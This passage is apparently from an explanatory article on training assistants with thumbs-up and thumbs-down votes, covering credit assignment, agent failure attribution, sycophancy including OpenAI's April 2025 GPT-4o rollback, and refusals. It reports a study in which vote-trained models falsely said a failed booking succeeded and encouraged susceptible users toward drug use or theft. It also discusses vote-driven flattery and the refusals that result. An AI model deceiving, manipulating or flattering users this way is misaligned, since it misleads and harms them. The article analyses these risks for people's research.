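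Few users write such sentences, but a developer might not need many. If a few hundred explained votes showed that people were thanking the assistant for its sympathy, the developer would have reason to distrust "bye" in the other votes too. This assumes that people who explain their votes are similar to those who don't, and that their explanations are right. NVIDIA's engineers found that explanations were not always right.

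## Assigning blame within a response

Even a developer who has a good idea why users dislike a kind of response still has to change the probabilities of particular words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a few paragraphs contain several hundred of them. A thumbs-down applies to the whole response, even if only one or two tokens in a wrong date caused it. Working out which part of a response or conversation led to the praise or blame is called credit assignment.

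### Equal blame for every token

Most training methods blame all tokens equally and rely on comparisons to sort them out. In GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and a checker or reward model scores each of them. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, give the formula for the *advantage*, which sets how strongly the update encourages or discourages response $i$:

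$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of the response, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. The update applies the same $A_i$ to every token in the response.

Suppose a policy generates eight answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" All eight begin with "The capital of Australia is", but six end in "Sydney" and two in "Canberra". If right answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The opening words appear in all eight answers, so the pushes on them cancel out. "Sydney" receives a total push of −3.46 and "Canberra" one of +3.46. The update isolates the wrong word because the answers differ only in the city name.

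A user of a deployed assistant normally sees only one answer. If that answer is "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the user presses thumbs-down, the policy becomes less likely to write any of those words, because there is no second answer to cancel the blame on "The capital of Australia is". Over many votes, the same opening will also appear in answers that users liked, but those answers will come from other conversations, which differ in many ways besides the wrong word. The developer could instead have a reward model score a new group of answers, but the blame would then depend on the reward model. If it gave every answer in the group the same low score, all the advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

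KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation) suits thumbs data better because it needs neither groups nor pairs, only responses marked good or bad. It first measures how much more likely the policy makes a response than a frozen reference copy does:

$$\rho(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss for one example is then

$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\bigl[1 - \sigma\bigl(\beta(\rho - z)\bigr)\bigr] & \text{if the response is marked good} \\ \lambda_U\,\bigl[1 - \sigma\bigl(\beta(z - \rho)\bigr)\bigr] & \text{if it is marked bad} \end{cases}$$

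where $\sigma$ is the function from DRIFT's loss, not a standard deviation. The reference point $z$ is an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference copy on average. The loss on a bad response falls as $\rho$ drops below $z$, and the loss on a good one falls as $\rho$ rises above it. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let the developer rebalance the data when downvotes are much more common than upvotes, or the reverse. Finally, $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss levels off. With $\beta = 0.1$, the push on a downvoted response is about 38 times weaker when $\rho$ is 50 below $z$ than when the two are equal. This limits the damage that a mistaken downvote can do.

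KTO doesn't identify which part of a response was at fault either. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so $\rho$ is also a sum, and the loss has the same slope with respect to each token's term. KTO adjusts the strength of the update only for the response as a whole, which may be one reason for its mixed results on chat logs.

### Rescoring a response in hindsight

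A follow-up message from the user can help distinguish the tokens at fault from the rest. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses these messages in a form of *self-distillation*, which trains a model to match what it does when it has extra information.

The model first computes the probability of each token in its response $y$, given the conversation so far, $x$. The developer then adds the user's next message, $o$, to the prompt, with a note that it is a future message to use as guidance. The model computes the probabilities of the same tokens again, without writing anything new. The advantage of token $y_i$ is the log of its new probability over its old one:

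$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

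| Token | Probability before | Probability after seeing the objection | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.84 | +0.18 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.15 | −1.39 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |

The comma gets most of the blame because the assistant should have stopped after "YES". Once the comma is there, "water is wet" is a natural continuation, even for a model given the objection. The correct part of the answer, "YES", becomes slightly more likely, whereas KTO would have made every token in the response less likely, including "YES".

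Kleine Buening and colleagues tested the method on conversations from WildChat. They started with the roughly 20,000 in WildFeedback, which had been selected for signs of feedback, and dropped about 6,000 that had no follow-up message. The rest yielded about 50,000 responses that were followed by another message. In a second run, they used the same number of randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

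| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B, before | Qwen3-4B, after | Qwen3-8B, before | Qwen3-8B, after | Qwen3-8B, after training on random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, corrected for length) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (maths and coding) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
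| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Chat and instruction-following improved in every run, though by less with two Olmo models. Only maths and coding fell by more than 0.1 points, for the smaller Qwen model and for the larger one after training on random conversations. The researchers think the method works best when the model is good at interpreting follow-ups.

The gains did not come from copying ChatGPT, because training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged responses lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. But the researchers report no run in which they shuffled the follow-ups between conversations, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from what users wrote.

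In some of the individual cases examined, the follow-up had nothing to do with the response. In one, a user received a draft email and then asked for 27 × 4, and the advantages were close to zero throughout. This is encouraging, but the evidence consists of heatmaps for a small set of examples. A change of subject sometimes produced slightly positive advantages. That may be right on average, since satisfied users move on, but users who have given up also change the subject.

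Whether a follow-up message counts for or against a response also depends on how the model interprets the message. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the method increases a reward that the user has in mind but never states. One of these assumptions is that the model treats the follow-up as evidence and applies Bayes' rule. Taken literally, this would teach the model to favour bad responses, because complaints are more common after bad responses, and so a complaint makes it more likely that the preceding response was bad. The method works in practice because the model is prompted to use the message as guidance, which it interprets as avoiding what the user complained about.

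Nor can the method distinguish a fault from a personal wish, such as the request for a vegan pasta recipe. In an assistant that serves a single person, however, learning such wishes is useful. In a simulation with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model to the original over 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. (The same language model played both the user and the judge.)

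### Critiques that follow the reasoning

Kara and Ersoy studied which kind of extra information works best. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 282 difficult maths problems in three ways. The first was GRPO, with a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second was self-distillation, in which the model rescored its own attempt after being given a reference solution. The third replaced the reference solution with a critique of the attempt, written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. The critique copied the correct steps, replaced the first wrong step with a correct one, and continued from there.

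They tested each version on 30 problems with 12 attempts at each.

| Training signal | Correct attempts, of 360 | Problems where the most common answer was right, of 30 | Problems solved at least once, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong (GRPO) | 71 | 8 | 23 |
| Reference solution | 110 | 13 | 26 |
| Step-by-step critique | 129 | 17 | 27 |

The test has only 30 problems, and the researchers used those same problems to choose the best checkpoint for each measure, which inflates the scores of all three methods. The critique leads the reference solution by only four problems in the middle column and one in the last, which could be chance, but its lead over GRPO is more convincing.

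The token advantages suggest why a critique might work better. A reference solution usually uses a different method and notation, so after reading it the model assigned lower probabilities to nearly all of its own words, even when its attempt was correct. The update therefore penalized differences in style as well as mistakes. The critique stayed close to the original attempt, so the negative advantages clustered around the mistake.

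Small changes to the critique's wording could spoil this. When the critic quoted the wrong step before correcting it, the advantages became mostly positive, and training would have reinforced the error. Kara and Ersoy suspect that this happens because language models tend to repeat text already in their prompt. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, without copying it, that step received negative advantages. A user who pastes back a false sentence and writes "this is wrong" might therefore make the sentence more likely, although the experiment did not include real users.

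### When there is only the downvote

Kleine Buening and colleagues' method can't be used when a user votes and leaves without replying. A developer could still tell the model that the response was bad and have it rescore the response's tokens. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on maths and programming problems rather than chat.

He et al. had a model attempt each problem. If the answer was wrong, they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the response was not correct and that the model would start over, without any clue about the error. At first, a second attempt raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by only 1.1 points. They then collected 6,000 revisions that had reached the right answer and trained the model on them, after which a second attempt added 5.0 points. They used the trained model to rescore new attempts token by token, telling it only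 whether each attempt was right or wrong.

Average accuracy on eight benchmarks rose from 49.8% to 60.3%, compared with 53.1% for GRPO. Rescoring without the revision training brought only marginal gains. So a model can learn to get more out of a bare "wrong", but it first needs examples of successful revisions. He et al. could select these by checking the final answers, but a chat log has no answer key, and a downvoted response may not need revising.

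In wrong attempts, the rescoring concentrated on a few tokens, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the model had located its mistake. They give one example, in which the blamed tokens were in a faulty argument about symmetry, but they did not compare blamed tokens with labelled errors across many attempts.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026) did make such a comparison, for models without revision training, in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*. They collected wrong attempts at logic puzzles and maths problems. One language model marked the errors and two others confirmed them. Each tested model then rescored its own attempts after reading either a reference solution or a critique. The researchers measured the difference, in standard deviations, between the signal just after the first error and the signal after correct sentences earlier in the same attempt.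 If the signal is useful, the "reaction" below should be positive, meaning that the model's predictions change more at the error than elsewhere. The "correction" should be negative, meaning that the model's own words after the error become less likely.

| What Qwen3-1.7B read before rescoring | Logic: reaction | Logic: correction | Hardest maths: reaction | Hardest maths: correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
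| Reference solution | −0.17 | +0.11 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | −0.62 | +0.78 | −0.54 |
| Its own critique | +0.16 | −0.07 | +0.18 | −0.07 |

The model barely reacted to its errors when given the reference solution, although it had all the information needed to find them. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error takes a search, which a model can carry out while writing a critique but not while rescoring text. If so, telling an untrained model that a user disliked the response should achieve even less.

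A written critique could therefore stand in for the missing message, but its accuracy in assigning blame depends on how well the critic guesses what went wrong. GPT-5.2 flagged a sentence within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of the wrong attempts, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in 18% to 21% of its own. Some of these hits may be luck, since the instructions encouraged the critics to flag too much. Even weak critiques had some value, because in a small training run on 320 puzzles, a model that criticised its own attempts achieved most of the improvement that GPT-5.2's critiques brought.

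A critique's explanation of why the text is wrong matters as well as where it locates the error. When the researchers cut the critiques of the logic puzzles down to quotations of the faulty sentences, the correction shrank from −0.62 to −0.16. When a larger model did the rescoring, the correction went from −0.79 to +0.21, so the faulty text became more likely. This fits Kara and Ersoy's finding that quoting a mistake can reinforce it.

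All of these critics had the reference solution, as did Kara and Ersoy's. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) has a model criticise its own failed answers to multiple-choice questions, which is closer to deployment, but it still gives the model the letter of the correct option. None of these studies tests a critic that has only a response and a user's thumbs-down.

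Their success rates would thus probably be lower in chat. In the invented example from the first section, 15 of every 100 downvoted responses contained an error. A critic as good as GPT-5.2 was in these tests would locate the error in about nine of them, and one as weak as Qwen3-1.7B in about three. If the critic also found fault with the other 85, most of the text it blamed would contain no error.

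A developer can limit the harm by not committing to one guess. If $A_i(c)$ is the advantage of token $i$ when the stand-in message names cause $c$, the average over the possible causes is

$$\bar{A}_i = \sum_c P(c \mid d, x)\,A_i(c)$$

Suppose someone downvotes a pasta recipe, and the developer estimates a 20% chance that they objected to the meat. If "bacon" has an advantage of −2 under that guess and 0 under all the others, its weighted average is −0.4. Averaging reduces the damage from a wrong guess, but it still requires estimating the chance of each cause, including the chance that nothing was wrong.

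Another option is to divide the blame using patterns in earlier votes. Suppose a reward model can read a partial response and estimate the chance that users will downvote the finished one. The blame for token $i$ is then the rise in the log of that estimate when the token appears:

$$b_i = \log P(d \mid x, y_{\le i}) - \log P(d \mid x, y_{<i})$$

If the estimated probability of negative feedback stays at 1% through the opening sentences, rises to 3% when the assistant apologises, and stays there, the apology gets all the blame (log 3, or about 1.10). But if the apology is only a sign that the user was already annoyed, the calculation assigns the blame to a specific part of the response that didn't cause the feedback.

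### Which step of a long session went wrong

Many assistants now work as agents, taking dozens of steps, such as searches, file edits and messages to other agents, before the user sees a result. A thumbs-down at the end could be about any of these steps. Research on *automated failure attribution* tries to find the responsible step. It uses runs known to have failed, so it does not address whether a downvoted session failed at all.

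Researchers define the responsible step in different ways. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) chooses the earliest step that introduced a decisive error that was never repaired. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduced the TraceElephant benchmark, chooses the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. If an agent misreads a date at step 3 and buys a non-refundable ticket at step 9, step 3 is responsible under the first definition and step 9 under the second. A developer who wants to train the agent to read dates correctly needs the first definition.

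The best-known benchmark is Who&When. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method in the original 2025 study named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on Who&When. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small program on labelled failures, using the words and character sequences in each step.

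| Failed runs | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | Five OpenAI and Anthropic models, asked directly | 43–52% |
| Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | The same models | 25–39% |
| LongRCA, 200-run subset | GPT-5.6 Sol, asked directly | 17.0% |
| LongRCA, 200-run subset | GPT-5.6 Sol, with Zhang and colleagues' search method | 30.0% |
| TraceElephant, natural failures | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
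| Who&When Pro, planted errors | RecordRoute | 88.5% |

The Who&When scores are rough because the test sets were small. The scores on the long runs are consistent with a test set of only 28 runs, of which the best model got 11 right. Even so, models have clearly improved since 2025, and long natural failures remain difficult. Runs in the full LongRCA collection average 156 steps, and half continued for at least 48 steps after the error. In one, an agent planning a trip mistook a nightly price for the cost of two nights. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but not this one.

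People find the task hard too. When two of Zhang and colleagues' annotators labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Some runs may have no single step that deserves all the blame.

The last two rows of the table show that planted errors can be misleading. RecordRoute found the exact step in most runs with a planted error but in only about a quarter of the natural failures. It still found 86.75% of the planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the content words, which suggests it was partly recognising the form of a planted error rather than what had gone wrong. It was more useful for producing a shortlist. On another set of natural failures, its top three guesses included the right step 77.8% of the time, compared with 34.6% for random guesses, though those runs averaged only about nine steps.

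A model's internal activations may also contain more information about the responsible step than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B. It found the right step in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs, compared with 14.3% for the best of three ways of asking the model. However, the classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled failures.

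An accuracy of 25% may still be useful in training, because the alternative, blaming every step equally, puts only about 0.6% of the blame on the right step in a run of 156 steps. But a locator's mistakes may follow a pattern. If it tends to choose the step where an error becomes visible, training will repeatedly penalise agents for reporting problems that an earlier step caused. Equal blame gives a much weaker training signal, but it doesn't single out the agent that reports the problem.

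Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it. They propose returning the agent to a saved point in the run, changing only the suspected part of its history, and letting it continue. Because agents behave somewhat randomly, this usually takes several runs with the change and several without it. For example, suppose an agent misread a date and then failed its task. If it fails in 18 of 20 runs with the misread date and in 4 of 20 with the correct one, the misread date probably caused the failure.

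Restoring a run is difficult. In one of Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests, runs restored from the same saved state always behaved like one another but differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases, or in 20 of 24 when the simulated tools failed more often. The saved state omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool would fail. Correcting the text that an agent reads also does not undo actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

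In chat, a developer can replace a suspect turn and regenerate the rest of the conversation, but still needs to know whether the same user would have downvoted the new version. The user has usually left, so the developer can't ask. An agent's task, by contrast, often comes with a test of success, such as whether the booking matches the request.

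## How disapproval teaches flattery

Finding the exact words a user objected to does harm if those words were true. Suppose a user shares a plan to open a café, the assistant points out that the rent would exceed the likely revenue, and the user presses thumbs-down. An accurate method of credit assignment would attribute the thumbs-down to the sentence about the rent. Training would then treat the user's dislike of the news as a fault in the answer, and make the assistant less likely to write sentences like it.

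An assistant trained on many such votes may become sycophantic, meaning it tells users what pleases them even when it is untrue or against their interests. It could avoid some of the downvotes by breaking bad news more gently. But agreement is easier to learn, because the user's opinion is usually in the prompt, while a correct and tactful answer requires knowledge of the subject.

### When agreement beats the truth

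In the invented example from the first section, users downvoted errors 4% of the time if they could spot them and 0.5% of the time if they couldn't. Consider only users who state a false belief, and suppose they downvote a correction 2% of the time. Let $f$ be the share who discover, before they vote, that the assistant has endorsed a mistake. Agreement then draws fewer downvotes than a correction if

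$$4f + 0.5(1-f) < 2, \quad \text{that is, if } f < 0.43$$

So correcting these users gets better feedback than agreeing with them only if more than 43% of them discover the mistake in time. If they downvote corrections just 1% of the time, the threshold is 14%. Agreement has no advantage if users react to corrections as well as they do to any other good answer. But even mild resentment may be enough to favor agreement, because people have little reason to check what they already believe, and the café owner may not discover the mistake for a year.

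Votes are seldom the only reward, however, and the others may penalise false answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia work out how training responds to a given reward in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In their idealised version, the trained policy gives each response a probability of

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{k\,r(x,y)}$$

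where $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, $r$ is the reward, and $k$ sets how strongly training favours high scores. If all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections have another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{k\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the first score minus the second.

Suppose a reward for accuracy scores corrections one point higher than agreement, while a reward for votes scores agreement two points higher. If votes have a weight of $w$ and accuracy a weight of $1-w$, then $\Delta = 2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$, and agreement earns more total reward when $w$ exceeds one third. The table shows the effect on an assistant that endorsed 20% of users' false beliefs before training, with $k = 2$.

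| Weight on votes | Agreement's lead in score | False beliefs endorsed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 3% |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 10% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | 40% |

With a weight of 0.2, the rate falls from 20% to 10%, so a developer who compared the assistant before and after training would see an improvement, even though the rate would have fallen to 3% without the votes. The result also depends on the starting rate. An assistant that initially endorsed only 1% of false beliefs would end up below 3% even with a weight of 0.5, because training has few agreeing responses to reinforce.

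To test how often public reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken opinion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with the reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the others.

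Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the responses, because that person holds any misconception the prompt contains. They did not test this, but it would apply to thumbs votes, which always come from the person who wrote the prompt.

They prove that the smallest correction is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs equal to the lead that such agreement has, which would be 0.5 points in the last row of the table. Applying the penalty requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, and the assistant may learn to exploit the program's mistakes during training.

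### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o combined the added thumbs signal with other changes, including fresher data and changes to the model's memory. According to OpenAI, each change had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model generally did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it.

None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI chose to trust users' reactions over the testers' impressions and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

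The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

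OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In the table above, this corresponds to raising the weight on votes. An A/B test scored partly on thumbs was very unlikely to catch the problem, because it favored the same responses as the new training signal.

OpenAI's account clearly establishes that it trained on votes, that the model became noticeably more sycophantic, and that good A/B results did not reveal this. The evidence that the votes caused the change is much weaker. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the vote signal, which would have settled the question.

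It is also unclear how new the signal was. A few days earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs feedback as part of how it normally teaches its models and said that this time it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Memory may also make sycophancy worse. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research at Meta makes a broad effect more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a profile of the user directly before a question. With the profile, the rate at which the models endorsed claims they should have challenged rose by about seven percentage points.

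The same researchers showed that training can produce flattery without user votes. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge instead. When the judge's instructions emphasised values like supportiveness and empathy, the model endorsed such claims about three percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. A developer who discovers flattery therefore can't assume that user votes caused it.

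### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

The classic evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023), which examined 15,000 choices people made between two responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices, all else being equal.

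Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people chose, though not always the best. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses. Optimising answers against the preference model used to train Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and decreased others.

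These results don't separate agreement with users who are right from agreement with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the two in 2026, using HH-RLHF and two other datasets. A language model graded how far each response agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim was correct. Each gap below is the share of comparisons in which people chose the response that agreed more with the user, minus the share in which they chose the one that agreed less.

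| | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Visitors to a public website | Crowdworkers playing the user | Annotators in five countries |
| All claims | +8.6% | +10.6% | +1.5% |
| Correct factual claims | +14.2% | +14.5% | +4.1% |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +23.4% | +3.4% | −2.3% |
| Low-stakes claims | +7.8% | +12.5% | +1.0% |
| High-stakes claims | +16.3% | +2.9% | +1.8% |

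The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets. Much of that preference is also for agreement with correct claims, where agreeing is the right response. This is evidence against the view that people always reward flattery.

The results in the Chatbot Arena column are more worrying for anyone who trains on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the voters are users judging answers on an open website. Their preference for agreement was strongest on wrong claims about morals and relationships, and it doubled when the stakes were high. That fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, although HH-RLHF has the larger gap overall. The two responses in Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models, so voters may have chosen the better model, which happened to be more agreeable.

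Training can teach flattery even if nobody giving feedback wants to be flattered. If most users' claims are correct, people will rightly prefer responses that agree with them, and a reward model may learn to reward agreement in general. That would be a spurious lesson, a behaviour learned because it coincided with better feedback, although it did not itself improve the responses.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, studied how people rate an assistant after talking to it. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy before agreement, to be supportive, or to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts. A fourth version had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version still ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time. The supportive version did so 44.7% of the time, the agreeable one 8.7%, and the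 one without special instructions 59.6%.

The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four assistants. On a five-point scale, the accurate assistant scored 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the fully agreeable one. The accurate one also scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the version without instructions. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the version without instructions.

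People rated the assistant that held its ground lowest, and their ratings did not distinguish one that was right 59.6% of the time under pressure from one that was right 8.7% of the time. However, the policy questions had no correct answers, so nobody knowingly chose a false answer over a true one. Naveed and Fain's instructions also changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to agree. If people disliked only the tone, a developer could fix the problem with gentler wording, without changing the content.

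### What models learn from simulated votes

Models can learn ways other than flattery to avoid disapproval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used KTO to train a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. They then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had already been through safety training.

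In one scenario, a user asked the assistant to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and tended to react badly when the assistant mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York. Kongsilp's simulated customers, who thanked a model for failed tasks, couldn't see the errors either, but in this scenario the model learned to exploit that.

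In another scenario, users sought support for things like drug use or theft and upvoted the assistant when it encouraged them. When the researchers made only 2% of users respond this way, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. This behaviour is easy to miss because a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of these users, and the average quality of the advice would barely change.

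Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes became manipulative in subtler ways.

These experiments show what training on votes can do, but they don't measure how often it happens. The simulated users voted on every conversation, and the susceptible ones had background descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Real users vote less often and give less obvious clues, though an assistant that remembers past conversations may have detailed information about them.

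### A writing assistant that helped more and pleased less

Users may also disapprove of useful help because it takes effort. In October 2026, Microsoft Research published *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues), an experiment in which 297 knowledge workers each wrote two documents with an AI assistant. One was a proposal about a four-day week for city employees and the other was a plan for hybrid working at a client company, and the order varied. The researchers randomly gave about half of the workers extra help with the first document.

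Before writing, the assistant in this version displayed a panel with questions about what the document should say, who would read it and what it should achieve. A second panel showed ways to structure the argument and points to consider. The other participants had an ordinary chat window beside their document.

| First document | With panels | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
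| Reported workload (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Quality, adjusted difference (1–4 scale) | +0.09 | |
| Helpfulness of the AI, adjusted difference (1–5 scale) | −0.34 | |
| Feeling of control, adjusted difference (1–5 scale) | −0.25 | |

The gain in quality was small but statistically significant, about 0.29 standard deviations. A language model graded the documents after the researchers removed the formatting, and its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters. The human raters marked a sample of 107 and found a larger advantage for the panels, but they saw the formatting, which may have influenced them.

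Some of the benefit appeared after participants had rated the assistant. Nobody had the panels for the second document, but people who had used them before wrote slightly better documents than the control group and gave the AI clearer instructions, in about the same time. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first document, compared with 46% of the control group, although only about half of each group answered the follow-up survey.

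A developer who read the lower helpfulness rating as a sign of worse output would have removed a feature that improved the output. But the users were not necessarily wrong. Their rating makes sense as a complaint about effort, because the panels took more than 11 minutes of their time for a modest improvement, and they could not compare their document with the one they would have written without help.

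The study was not preregistered, and it measured survey ratings rather than thumbs votes. But if votes follow the same pattern, training on them would discourage an assistant from asking questions before it starts work. Meta's assistant did ask fewer follow-up questions after training on hearts.

### Users who complain about flattery

Developers still have good reason to keep votes. Users downvote wrong answers and broken features as well as unwelcome truths, so a developer who ignored votes would lose evidence of real faults. The people in Sharma and colleagues' data favoured truthful responses, and the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored corrections higher for most prompts. Naveed and Fain's results also suggest that flattery has diminishing returns, since making an already agreeable assistant more agreeable did not raise its ratings.

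Users also object to flattery itself. OpenAI monitored user feedback, among other signals, in the two days after it launched the GPT-4o update, and later thanked the people who had spoken up. It does not say whether thumbs-downs became more common after the launch, but the results of the earlier A/B test, which counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had looked good. Users can explain in a written complaint that flattery is the problem, which they can't do with a thumbs-down alone.

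People also complain about flattery only when they notice it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. In its experiments, participants who received sycophantic advice about personal conflicts were more convinced that they were in the right, and more likely to say they would return, than those who received non-sycophantic advice (Scientific American, *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*). Yet participants rated both kinds of advice as about equally objective (Fortune, 2026).

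In the calculation above, obvious flattery has a high $f$ because many users realise the assistant is only agreeing with them, so votes may well discourage it. Subtle flattery has a low $f$, so training on votes would tend to remove the flattery users can recognise and keep the flattery they mistake for an objective opinion.

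## How disapproval changes what a model refuses

Training on disapproval can also make an assistant refuse more often or less often. If users downvote bad answers, the assistant may learn not to answer, even when it could have given a better answer. If users downvote correct refusals, it may learn to comply with requests it should decline. Both problems can result from training on the same set of votes.

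### From bad answers to refusals

Suppose an assistant responds to a certain kind of medical question with a bad answer half of the time, a refusal 30% of the time and a good answer 20% of the time. Users downvote the bad answers, and training lowers their probability from 0.5 to 0.1. Probabilities must add up to one, so the other 0.4 has to go somewhere. If refusals and good answers share it in proportion to their existing probabilities, both grow by a factor of

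$$\frac{1 - 0.1}{1 - 0.5} = 1.8$$

Refusals rise from 0.30 to 0.54, so the assistant now refuses most of these questions, although nobody asked it to.

Gradient descent, the usual training method, can favour refusals even more. Imagine that the policy keeps a separate score $z_j$ for each response and turns the scores into probabilities proportional to $e^{z_j}$. A small step of size $\eta$ against the bad answer lowers its score and raises every other score by

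$$\Delta z_j = \eta\,\pi(j \mid x)$$

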